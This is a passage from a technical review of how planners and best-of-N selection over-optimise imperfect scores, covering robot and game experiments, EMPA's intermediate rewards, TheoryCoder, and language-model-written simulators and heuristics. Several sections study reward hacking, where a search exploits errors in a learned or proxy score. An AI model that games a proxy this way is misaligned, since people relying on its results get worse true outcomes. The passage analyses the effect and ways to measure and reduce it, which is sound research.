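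Selection treats rare outputs very differently, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows with an exact calculation. An imaginary model can produce five outputs. The best has a true reward of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time, with a proxy score of 0.8. The rarest appears 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of only 0.1, but it gets the highest proxy score, 1.0. Wahi's formula gives these averages for best-of-N selection:

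| Outputs sampled | Proxy score of the chosen output | True reward of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight samples usually include the best output and seldom include the rarest. With 1,000 samples, the rarest output almost certainly appears, and the selector picks it.

Wahi also compared selection with two other ways of optimising against the same proxy. The first, an idealised version of training a model's weights, adjusts the probability of each output freely. Its true reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The second, a stand-in for editing a prompt, can adjust the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. Its true reward ends at 0.60.

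The restriction protects the third method only because the error is on a rare output. Wahi's second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model produces. Selecting from just two samples then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, and the restricted method lowers it to 0.04. Limiting how far an optimiser can move doesn't help if the error is close to where it starts. The five outputs are invented, so they show what can happen but not how often.

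### Experiments that strengthen the search

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect on simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, it simulates 256 noisy variations of what that policy would do over the next 20 steps. A network trained on pairwise comparisons of robot behaviour scores these plans, and the robot takes the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search spreads the weight widely, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the top-scoring plans. The simulator is exact, so it can't cause the errors.

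| Task and source of labels | Imitation policy alone | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping (Hopper), crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
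| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

All the figures are true returns. In most rows, hard search works very well with the true reward and badly with the learned one, so the learned reward is the cause of the poor results. The exception is Hopper, where hard search made the robot fall over even with the true reward, because the search looked only 20 steps ahead and the fall came later. In a window-opening task, hard search with a learned reward raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392.

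Ranking accuracy on new pairs, the usual test of a learned score, did not predict these failures. The drawer score trained on 500 synthetic labels ranked 88% of new pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return on the planner's own candidate plans was only 0.07. The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could decide, yet hard search using the score trained on them never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The missing information was in 55 pairs that the labeller could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose trained a score on the true order of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs.

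The experiments also varied the number of candidates in best-of-N selection on the drawer task. Taking one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755. Choosing the best of 16 with a score trained on 500 pairs lowered this to 530. With a score trained on 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single action at every number of candidates tested. Collecting half of the 500 labels from the planner's own behaviour raised the hard-search result from 504 to 834. The experiments used small networks and mostly 10 or 20 runs per setting.

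In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a hand-written score closer to EMPA's goal gradient. The score rewards a robot arm for moving its gripper towards an object, grasping it and carrying it to its destination, and penalises safety violations. They put the errors in the simulator, for example by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, and let the planner choose from up to 75 candidate movements.

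Across all 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised safe completions slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. The harm was concentrated in certain tasks, which Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed it clearly. In one task, where the arm had to place a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's reward for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

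These errors would also affect a planner that accepts only wins. If its world model is wrong, it can find a win that exists only in the simulation, and a larger search budget gives it more chances to find one. In the robot experiment, the planner chose more movements that it wrongly predicted to be safe as the number of candidates grew. Even when Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

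A planner can rely less on the top score by choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates. This raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of simulator error, but by only slightly more than one percentage point for another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalizes a language model's answer when it looks unfamiliar to the reward model. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-N selection improved and then declined as the number of answers grew, while the cautious version kept improving.

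### Game trees where deeper search plays worse

Decades earlier, researchers had found that more search can lead to worse decisions in two-player games. Minimax search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming each player picks their best move. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax made the program choose worse moves, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*.

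Lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse play, is uncommon in real games. *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that found a strong link between deeper search and better play. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports a later explanation by Nau and several colleagues that the effect is strongest when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the score takes only a few values. The effect has also appeared in single-player problems such as path-finding.

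Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. The critical rate is the probability that each alternative to the correct move turns the win into a loss. They ran the search on 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, so that every alternative lost, larger budgets led to worse decisions in every version they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

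The averaging causes this. Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. The position is a win right after the correct move and a loss right after the wrong one, so the share of wins differs by 100 percentage points. One move later, all the positions that follow the correct move are wins, but so are half of those that follow the wrong one, so the difference is 50 points. It halves with each further move and is about 0.1 points after ten. A search that averages over many deep positions therefore gives the two moves nearly the same value, even if it scores every position perfectly. In over-optimisation, by contrast, the planner finds the highest score, but the score is wrong.

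*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), first presented in 1985, tested a game-playing program with two scoring functions. Deeper search made the program play worse when the scoring function recognised wins only at the bottom level of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels.

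## What the game experiments found

Most of the failures described so far were derived by hand from EMPA's published formulas and search loop. EMPA's results in real games give a better idea of how often such failures matter, but they seldom show which part of the agent caused a failure.

### How EMPA compared with people

Tsividis and colleagues paid each of their 300 players to try six of the 90 games. They told the players only that the arrow keys and the space bar controlled the game. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts, and players had to finish one level to reach the next. Players could restart a level or give up on a game after several minutes without progress. EMPA played every game ten times.

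The main measure was learning efficiency. If a game has $L$ levels and a player wins $w$ of them in $t$ steps, the efficiency is

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{L} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01, while one who completes only two in 500 steps scores 0.4 × 2/500 = 0.0016.

EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the games and less efficient in about a third. In 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. The second player above is 16% as efficient as the first, so this range is wide enough to include an agent that fails three levels out of five.

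The measure counts only steps in the real game, not simulated ones. EMPA could spend up to 24 hours computing its moves in each game, while people usually learned a game in minutes. A misleading score that only slows the search doesn't reduce EMPA's efficiency unless the search runs out of budget, so the comparison with people would miss many of the milder problems with the score.

Double DQN and Rainbow, two deep-learning agents well known for playing Atari games in the late 2010s, also played the games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. People and EMPA could finish Zelda within 500 steps, but Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four of the five levels and had not won the last one after a million. Rainbow did no better on average. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when both agents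 were still moving at random. The gap between EMPA and these agents reflects everything EMPA has that they lack, including its built-in knowledge, so it is weak evidence about intermediate rewards.

Tsividis and colleagues sorted the objects in 78 games into those that help the player directly, those that are useful as tools, those that do harm or waste time, and those that make no difference. EMPA touched objects from these groups in much the same proportions as people did. We would expect a larger difference if the score had often drawn EMPA to useless objects. But these are overall proportions, which could hide a few games where the score misled it badly.

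### Removing parts of the planner

Tsividis and colleagues also tested five weakened versions of the planner, five times each. The versions lacked subgoals, goal gradients, both, the novelty filter, or all three.

Removing any one part hurt the agent, mainly because it could then no longer win a single level in some games. Removing several parts together caused more of these failures and lowered average efficiency further. Tsividis and colleagues describe the failure rates as comparable to Double DQN's. They attribute many failures to games in which the player must reach several subgoals in a particular order before receiving any reward.

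This is the best evidence that EMPA's intermediate rewards help, but it doesn't show how they help. Removing subgoals changes at least three things:

- States no longer earn points for having fewer target objects.
- Short-term searches no longer stop when they reach a subgoal, so they have to find a suspected win or an untried contact.
- The planner has to find the whole route in one search, with one table of facts for the novelty filter.

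The last change alone could cause a failure. In the earlier corridor with a diamond at each end, the filter discards the route to both diamonds, whatever the score. To separate the effects, an experimenter could keep the points but stop searches from ending at subgoals, then remove the points and let searches end there. Tsividis and colleagues report neither test. If the early stops mattered more than the points, most of the benefit would come from dividing the task into short searches rather than from the reward.

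Removing only the goal gradient may be a cleaner test, because it should change the score but not the conditions for ending a search. In the published algorithm, no search ends because two objects are close. Tsividis and colleagues say that removing subgoals and gradients affected both the rewards and the ending conditions, but they describe the three versions together, so this may not be true of each one.

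To estimate how much that would matter, suppose the avatar is in open space, nothing else moves, and the planner breaks ties in favour of the oldest state. Without the gradient, the search spreads evenly in all directions. The filter keeps one state for each combination of square and facing direction, and the planner simulates six actions from each of those states.

| Node budget | Distance within which the search is sure to find a diamond |
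|---|---|
| 200 | 3 steps |
| 500 | 4 steps |
| 1,000 | 6 steps |

With the gradient, the planner can walk straight to a diamond ten steps away after simulating about 60 states. Losing the gradient should therefore hurt performance most in games where the targets are far apart. The published results summarise each version's performance across all the games, so they don't test this prediction.

It is also unclear from the summary whether any game became easier without the intermediate rewards. If the rewards helped the agent in thirty games and led it into dead ends in five, removing them would still look harmful overall. Any games where removal helped would be the best places to look for misleading rewards.

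The novelty filter discards some states the planner needs, but the agent still did worse without it. In some games, the computing time the filter saves must therefore outweigh the loss of those states.

Tsividis and colleagues also ran versions of EMPA that explored by making random moves instead of planning to touch unfamiliar objects. These versions failed badly in games where the player has to get past several obstacles before discovering how to win, even though their planners still had subgoals and goal gradients for winning. An agent can therefore fail to win any levels because its planner scores states poorly or because it never discovers what to aim for, and its efficiency is zero either way.

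### Where the full agent failed

EMPA did especially badly in three games. In Sokoban and Boulderdash 2, at most two of its ten runs won even one level. In the third game, which the text does not name, no run got past the first level. Ahmed and colleagues later listed Sokoban and Push Boulders 1 as games that EMPA played poorly.

Tsividis and colleagues do not explain these failures. Ahmed and colleagues say that EMPA's planning is too slow for complex games because its simulator needs a lot of computation, but they report no measurements to support this. The rest of this discussion is inference from the rules of the games and the published algorithm.

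**Sokoban.** EMPA probably did learn how boxes and holes work. Bait also involves pushing boxes into holes, and EMPA won all five Bait levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. But the player wins Bait by taking a key to a door, and only needs to move a box when that helps. In Sokoban every box has to go into a hole, so it is much easier to ruin the level with a push that earns points.

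The novelty filter is another possible cause. A ten-by-ten board with three boxes has about 400 facts about the avatar's position and direction, 300 about the positions of the boxes, and a few about missing boxes, so the planner can keep only about 700 states in a search. Trying six actions from each produces about 4,200 simulated states, and then there is nothing left to explore. EMPA's long-term budget passes that number after three doublings, so further doublings would not help from the same starting position.

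The two variants of Sokoban, one with portals and one with dirt that can fill the holes, complicate the explanation. Both use the same score, and at most one of them can be the unnamed game, so in at least one variant EMPA won a level in three or more of its ten runs. The score and the filter don't make every level of this kind impossible, so the layouts must matter too. A score isn't always necessary either, since Ahmed and colleagues' planner solved four of five Sokoban levels by blind search once it had a correct simulator.

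**Boulderdash 2.** Unlike in the original Boulderdash, one kind of enemy turns dirt into diamonds. EMPA treats clearing the board of diamonds as a possible way to win, but it may never get to test this if new ones keep appearing. Extra diamonds also shrink the subgoal reward for taking one, from about 1.4 points with nine on the board to 0.11 with 30. By comparison, the penalty for returning to the same square and facing the same way can be 30 points in a game with moving objects.

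There are other plausible causes. Moving enemies and falling boulders keep producing new facts, so the novelty filter discards less. Tsividis and colleagues note that their game engine slows down considerably when a level contains many objects. Boulderdash levels are full of dirt, so some runs may have used up their 24 hours. The need to collect nine diamonds is a less likely cause, because the original game has the same requirement and, unless it is the unnamed game, EMPA won at least one of its levels in three or more runs.

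In **Push Boulders 1**, the player has to reach an exit through a maze blocked by deadly ore. Boulders destroy green ore but not silver ore. There is only one exit, so the exit count doesn't change until the player wins. The goal gradient pulls the avatar towards the exit, but if it ignores walls, as the published description suggests, it will often point the wrong way. Because green ore can be destroyed, EMPA also has reason to test whether destroying all of it wins the game. The score would then reward destroying any piece of green ore, even one that isn't in the way.

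These explanations all fit the results, but the agent could also have failed because its search budget was too small, even if its score was perfect. To find the cause, a researcher could change one part of the agent at a time in the games where it failed.

| Change to the agent | What it would suggest if the agent then won |
|---|---|
| Give the planner the true rules | The agent had learned the wrong rules or the wrong goal |
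| Raise the node budget and the time limit | The search had stopped too soon |
| Turn off the novelty filter | The filter had discarded part of the winning plan |
| Accept only plans that win | The agent had committed to a harmful subgoal |
| Replace the score and keep everything else | The score had sent the search the wrong way |

Tsividis and colleagues already tested weakened planners with some of these changes. Their results for Sokoban alone would be more useful here than the averages over all the games.

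Even these tests might not identify a single cause. In the earlier example of a diamond behind a wall, EMPA's search fails with a budget of 200. Either a budget of 1,000 or a distance measured along open squares would fix this, so we could correctly blame the budget or the score. In the corridor with two diamonds, the agent can win if the designer either turns off the filter or lets searches end at subgoals. Blaming the reward for a failure means that changing the reward alone would have fixed it, though other changes might have fixed it too.

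### Giving a planner the true rules

*Language and Experience* includes the first test in the table, but it tests a different planner, the one that scores collisions instead of whole states. The study used ten VGDL games with four levels each and ran its agent twenty times in each condition. Before acting, the agent simulates the next three steps ten times, and it replans if the simulations show a death or an unexpected change in reward.

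A version of the agent that was given the true rules solved most of the games in its first life. The ordinary agent, which had to learn the rules, typically solved all ten games within ten lives, while the median person solved nine. The difference between the two versions suggests that the ordinary agent lost most of its lives because it had to learn the rules, rather than because of how it planned with them.

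This can't be applied to EMPA's failures, because the planner is different and the ten games include neither Sokoban nor Boulderdash. They do include Relational, where the newer planner's reward for making tools should help, and the ordinary agent did well there. About 40% of people failed to solve even two of its four levels, and only about 25% matched the agent's efficiency. This is some evidence that including tools in the score helps, but the agent also tests combinations of objects more systematically than most people do, and the study did not measure the two effects separately.

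Relational was also difficult for agents that already had good information. In another experiment, each agent played for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent. Performance generally improved over ten generations, but in Relational later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. *Language and Experience* attributes this partly to dead ends, because one wrong push can make a level unwinnable. With only two lives, an agent has little chance to recover. A planner that knows the true rules can still make an irreversible mistake if the consequences lie beyond the steps it simulates.

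### The 2026 rerun

Botos and colleagues tested EMPA again on games from a brain-imaging study. Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues had recorded the players' brain activity for *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), which compared it with the rules EMPA inferred. Botos and colleagues repeated that comparison and found that EMPA's rules predicted activity better than a layer of Double DQN did in 19 of 23 brain regions. The comparison left out EMPA's planning, so it provides no evidence about intermediate rewards.

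The overall rates given earlier come from 104 of 162 levels (64%) for EMPA, 70 of 108 (65%) for DeepSeek V3.2, the best reasoning model, and 1,303 of 1,728 (75%) for people. These totals count each repeat of a level separately.

People had an advantage in this count. They played each level for 60 seconds, then moved on whether or not they had won, while agents had to win a level twice in a row to advance. The totals are multiples of nine, the number of levels in each game, which suggests that levels an agent never reached count as unsolved. If so, an agent that could solve every level except the third would score two out of nine (22%), while a person with the same ability would score eight (89%). When Botos and colleagues compared learning speeds, they removed the later levels from the human data in the same way, but the 75% comes from the original procedure.

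They also give results for each game, with the agent labelled "EMPA 2.0":

| Game | Levels solved by people | Levels solved by EMPA | Median steps to first win, people | Median steps to first win, EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 78% | 6% | 75 | 127 |
| Zelda | 93% | 13% | 62 | 197 |
| Lemmings | 78% | 22% | 46 | 298 |
| Helper | 79% | 72% | 71 | 360 |
| Chase | 54% | 77% | 124 | 455 |
| Avoid George | 63% | 89% | 86 | 400 |
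| Plaque Attack | 86% | 100% | 47 | 351 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. EMPA averages 54% across the seven games, compared with 64% overall. DeepSeek V3.2 averages 87% in the same table, far above its overall 65%, so Botos and colleagues may have counted unreached levels differently there. They write that Helper and Lemmings were harder for all agents, and that Avoid George and Plaque Attack remained challenging for all. For EMPA, the table supports this only in Lemmings. In the table, EMPA does better than people in Avoid George and Plaque Attack, and nearly as well as they do in Helper.

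The results for Bait and Zelda are the most surprising, because Tsividis and colleagues had presented both games as successes. In 2021, a game's rules stayed the same across levels, and changes such as moving keys or dirt cannons appeared in separate variants. The newer versions are harder because the brain-imaging study put many of these changes into later levels of the same game. The rule requiring two wins in a row may also have hurt EMPA, since it sometimes keeps exploring after a win and one difficult level can block all the later ones. Neither explanation has direct support, and the cause could also be a difference in the software.

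The early levels of Avoid George require the player to keep at least one citizen calm for 500 steps. EMPA cannot represent a goal of that kind, but if the table is right, it still solved 89% of the levels. Half of its first wins took between 400 and 406 steps, which would make sense if most came from surviving until a timer ran out. This fits the earlier argument that a planner can win survival games by avoiding losses, even if its score includes the wrong winning condition.

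### Playing without a hand-written score

At each step, the reasoning models received a list of coloured objects with their positions and the history of the game so far. They had no simulator, tree search or hand-written score. The instructions described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. The models could also read their own reasoning from earlier steps. When Botos and colleagues turned reasoning off and left only past observations and actions, DeepSeek V3.2 went from solving 65% of levels to 18%.

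An agent can therefore match EMPA's overall result without a designer's formula for counts and distances. But the models may still use counts and distances when they reason. In one run of Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 saw two unfamiliar objects, worked out that they were 8 and 15 steps away, and decided to go to the nearer one first. That object was the door, which it couldn't use without the key. It later fetched the key and returned to the door to win. On its next attempt, it planned to get the key first.

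EMPA's goal gradient would also have favoured the nearer object, but its formula is fixed and only the objects it applies to can change. The language model chose this rule itself and dropped it once it understood the game. Some of the Qwen models were less flexible and repeated their first winning route exactly, including unnecessary detours, even after describing a shorter one. Across the eight models, the median number of steps for a repeat win was between 45 and 88, compared with 34 for EMPA and 32 for people. There was less of this repetition in larger Qwen models and almost none in the DeepSeek models.

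EfficientZero, a deep-learning agent in the same study, also plays without a hand-written score. It learns a simulator and estimates of how good each state is, then plans with Monte Carlo tree search. In the table of results by game, it solved an average of 80% of levels. However, it first trained on three easier levels the researchers had designed for each game, and it sometimes needed far more experience than EMPA. In Zelda, a quarter of its first wins took more than 24,000 steps.

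These comparisons can't show how much EMPA's intermediate rewards contributed, because the agents differ in almost everything else. EMPA starts with the types of rules that VGDL allows and a working game engine. The language models start with whatever they learned from their training data, which Botos and colleagues could not control for. They also tested only Qwen and DeepSeek models, so 65% is not an upper limit for language models. They ran EMPA only as a complete agent. A direct test would run it on these games with and without its intermediate rewards, using the same learned rules and node budget.

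## Subgoal tests, learned scores and heuristics written by language models

EMPA's designers wrote its score and chose the weights by hand. Other researchers have replaced hand-written scores with yes-or-no tests, search results, trained networks and code from language models. Each replacement saves the designer some work, but the designer must still supply something else.

| Replacement | What it spares the designer | What the designer still has to supply |
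|---|---|---|
| Subgoals with a yes-or-no test | Weights and distances | The subgoals, and tests for dead ends |
| A potential computed by search | Guessing how far away a win is | A search that can already solve the level |
| A bonus trained on the planner's own results | The formula | Thousands of games in which the agent sometimes scores |
| A heuristic that a language model writes as code | The formula and the programming | A way to tell good heuristics from bad ones |

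### Subgoals with a test attached

TheoryCoder, built by Ahmed and colleagues, plans without a score. A designer first writes a few abstract actions, listing each one's conditions and effects. A standard planning program then finds a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal. For each action in the sequence, a breadth-first search looks for key presses that produce its effects. The search runs in a simulator that a language model, GPT-4o, wrote in Python after seeing a few moves. A short function checks every simulated state, and the search stops at the first one that has all the effects.

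For Sokoban, Ahmed and colleagues wrote one abstract action, pushing a box into a hole. Its condition is that the box is not yet in a hole, and its effect is that the box is in one. With that effect alone, a plan could put one box in a hole while pushing another into a corner, where the avatar can't get behind it, so they added a second effect, that no box is stuck. If the search reaches a state where one box is in a hole but another is stuck, it now keeps looking for a different way to put the first box in a hole.

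How well this works depends on what the test counts as stuck. In the two-box level shown earlier, the bad push leaves box 2 against a wall but not in a corner, so a test that checked only for boxes in corners would accept the push. A better test would also compare the positions of the remaining boxes and holes. An exact test would have to determine whether the level can still be solved, which is as hard as the original problem.

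A gap in the test could also be hard to diagnose. If the search for a later box fails, the published algorithm treats the simulator as probably wrong, then prompts the language model to correct it or tries an exploratory plan. It does not go back and store the earlier box differently.

Other games needed their own tests. In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with keys and doors, an agent that drops its key in a doorway blocks its own path, so the abstract action for dropping an object has the extra effect that the object is not near a door. In Push Boulders 1, the abstract action is moving from one region of the maze to the next, and its only effect is that the avatar is in the new region. No test checks whether the avatar has used up a boulder it will need later, and the levels in the experiment evidently didn't require such a test.

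Ahmed and colleagues timed the planner with and without the abstract actions, stopping it after 500 seconds. The times are averages over five runs.

| Level | With abstract actions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban 1 | 24.58 s | timed out |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.40 s | 149.70 s |
| Sokoban 3 | 0.13 s | 2.61 s |
| Sokoban 4 | 0.24 s | 0.76 s |
| Sokoban 5 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| Push Boulders 1, level 2 | 30.11 s | 432.58 s |
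| Push Boulders 1, level 3 | 434.89 s | timed out |
| Push Boulders 1, level 4 | 8.14 s | 59.73 s |

The first level of Push Boulders 1 is missing because it needs no abstract steps. The gain ranges from about twofold on the last Sokoban level to more than 370-fold on the second. On level 3 of Push Boulders 1, dividing the maze into regions barely kept the search within the time limit.

EMPA's experiments left open whether its subgoals helped by awarding points or by dividing the task into shorter searches. These timings help answer that question. TheoryCoder uses breadth-first search with no score in both conditions, so its gain comes from the shorter searches. Much of EMPA's gain may come from them too, but the two planners differ enough that this is only a plausible guess.

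TheoryCoder solved all nine levels of the two games, both of which EMPA had played poorly. The reasoning model o1, which wrote out its moves directly, solved two of the nine with up to six attempts per level. But TheoryCoder's designers had written abstract actions for these particular games, while EMPA applies one formula to every game. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that writing abstractions by hand is tedious and that people may disagree about which ones are right.

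### Having a language model write the subgoals

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, an agent that uses GPT-4o to write abstract actions for a game, along with the Python functions that test whether their effects hold. GPT-4o works from a description of the goal and a few toy examples, such as an action "eat" that requires the food to be uneaten and results in it being eaten. The agent keeps these actions and tests and reuses them in later games.

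In the first game, a labyrinth, the model wrote an action for moving on top of an object and reused it in a maze and in Sokoban. In BabyAI, it learned to pick up objects and unlock doors, then combined the two skills in three larger tasks. It failed one, as every other agent did, but was the only agent to solve both of the others.

Reusing abstractions also reduced the number of tokens (the units of text that language models process) the agent used. On the third combined task, it used 2,454 tokens with its earlier abstractions and 45,017 without them. Over all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, compared with about 157,000 for a reasoning model that wrote out its moves directly and about 438,000 for WorldCoder, an earlier agent that writes a simulator but no abstract actions. On the easiest tasks, writing out the moves directly used the fewest tokens.

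These results don't show whether a language model would have thought of the stuck-box test, because the Sokoban task was easy enough for every agent to solve and mainly required moving to a position. TheoryCoder-2 did have trouble with some of its other tests. When the game listed doors as "open_door" and "closed_door", the model wrote functions that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the list of objects. It wrote correct functions consistently once Ahmed and colleagues described each door as an object that could be closed or locked. The designer no longer has to write the subgoals, but still has to describe the game in a way the model interprets correctly.

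### Potentials taken from a search

Unlike a yes-or-no test, a potential can show whether the planner is getting closer to a subgoal. The best potential is the true value of each state. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, approximated this value by solving the puzzle from each state with A\*, a search method that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. If the solution takes $d(s)$ steps, the potential of state $s$ is $-d(s)$, so each step along the solution earns 1 point.

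A\* also detects dead ends, because it finds no solution from them. Yang and colleagues assign a bonus of $-d(s)-1$ to a step from a solvable state into an unsolvable one, and add nothing to later steps. In the two-box level, which takes eleven moves to solve, the bad push would receive −12 points and the first step of the winning route would receive 1, whereas EMPA scores the bad push higher.

They used this potential to train a policy, not to guide a planner. On 100 levels with one box, the agent learned about four times as fast with the potential as without it. On levels with two or three boxes, the agent with the potential learned to solve the levels within 50,000 steps, while the agent without it solved only about a fifth of them. The results are averages over five training runs, and the test levels came from the same set as the training levels.

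The weaker agent already had an object-count reward. The game gave it 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, took the point away if the box came off, gave 10 points for finishing and subtracted 0.1 for each step. On levels with several boxes, this count evidently didn't provide enough guidance within the training time.

The potential is not always exact, because Yang and colleagues guide A\* with the sum of the distances between every unplaced box and every empty target. With several boxes, this sum can overestimate the remaining distance, so A\* may return a longer solution than necessary. Their rule for dead ends also departs from the standard form of a potential. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a win. If it ruins the level at once, its bonuses total −11. If it first gets within two steps of winning and then ruins the level, they total 8 − 3 = 5. Two routes to the same unsolvable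 position can therefore earn different totals, which cannot happen with a potential function, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not cover this case.

Another departure, probably harmless, is that the bonus leaves out the discount factor, although training used 0.99. As a result, a step forward and back gains 0.01 points, far less than the penalty for the two steps.

A planner has little use for this method, because computing the potential requires solving the level first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails on levels too hard for A\* to solve in reasonable time. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every level efficiently as levels grow. The method is better suited to compressing many known solutions into one policy that can play without searching.

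### Rewards tuned to a planner's limits

A planner that can look only a few steps ahead may earn more of the reward its designer cares about if it plans with a different reward. Around 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis optimised this internal reward, judging it only by how much of the designer's reward the agent earned. Most applications were small, and the designer still had to choose which features the internal reward could depend on.

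The Atari experiment by Guo and colleagues removed that step by using a neural network that works from the screen. During each simulation, the planner uses the reward

$$R_{\text{planner}}(s,a) = R_{\text{game}}(s,a) + b_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $b_\theta$ is the bonus that a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ computes for each action from the last four screens. The planner runs 100 simulations of 100 frames each and chooses an action every fourth frame, so it looks 25 decisions ahead.

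During training, the planner chooses its real moves at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The training program then adjusts $\theta$ so that moves followed by above-average game points become more likely. It can do this because each estimated value is an average of simulated rewards, which lets the program calculate how a small change in the bonus would change the planner's choice. Training lasted up to 5,000 games or a million steps.

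How much the bonus helped varied widely between games:

| Game | Ordinary planner | Planner with bonus | Ordinary planner with extra search (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

In StarGunner, learning a bonus helped far more than any practical amount of extra search, but in Asterix it helped less than doubling the search depth. The bonus may have slightly hurt performance in Up'n Down, though scores there varied a lot from one play to the next.

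This method doesn't guarantee the best plan, but it uses the game score to correct the bonus. If a bonus draws the planner to the wrong target, the score suffers and training adjusts the bonus away from that target. The training signal at each step is proportional to the difference between the points just earned and the average so far. In a game that gives one point for winning, that difference is zero until the agent first wins, so the agent can't start learning in the kind of game where a planner most needs an intermediate reward. The method also needs thousands of games, while EMPA has to learn from a few hundred moves. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each bonus with the same search settings, so their experiment doesn't show whether a bonus tuned to one search depth would suit another.

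### Heuristics written as code

A language model can propose a score without playing thousands of games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator in Python from a game's rules and records of five games. They tested the simulator against those records and sent any errors back to the model to fix. A tree search then ran 1,000 simulations with the finished simulator to choose each move.

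They also had the model write *value functions*, which estimate how good a position is for a player. Nobody had the correct values to check these against, so the model wrote several versions, and agents using them played a tournament inside the learned simulator. The tournament could also include an agent with no value function, which estimated a position's value by playing ten random games from it.

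The value functions helped in only two of the ten games, a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 possible moves and a negotiation game called Bargaining. In the other eight they neither helped nor hurt, so the final agent did not use them. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes them as a significant improvement to search.

The agent's results against a planner that had the true rules but no value function fit this pattern. In the larger tic-tac-toe, the agent used a written value function and won 88% of games when it moved first and 37% when it moved second, an average of 62.5%. In Connect Four, neither side used a value function, and the agent's average was 48.5%.

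The value functions may have made so little difference because random games already gave the search some information about a position. A random game of Connect Four always ends, usually with a winner. In Sokoban, random moves almost never win, so a written heuristic might matter much more. Lehrach and colleagues did not test such puzzles, as all ten of their games were for two players.

The tournament is a sensible way to choose a heuristic because it measures how well the agent plays with each one, rather than how plausible the heuristic looks. However, it takes place inside the learned simulator, so if the simulator has the wrong winning condition, the tournament will favour the heuristic that best guides the agent to that wrong condition.

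### A simulator that passes its tests and still loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a simulator can have the wrong winning condition without anyone noticing. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule to a small board game, so that the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent ones.

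A simulator without the rule can correctly predict every move in a sample of random games. It was also right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. Yet an agent that planned with it scored 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, while an equal opponent scored 49.5%. These figures come from 4,800 games with a hand-built copy that played like the simulator a language model had written.

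Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from checking $N$ random games:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{cost of the missing rule} \times (1-p)^N$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a random game reveals the rule. With $p = 0.025$ and a loss of 9.1 percentage points when the rule is missed, five games fail to reveal the rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 8 points. A hundred games fail to reveal it 8% of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.7 points. The formula assumes that the language model will add the rule once the sample reveals it, but in his experiments, the models did not recover a rule missing from the written instructions, however many examples they saw.

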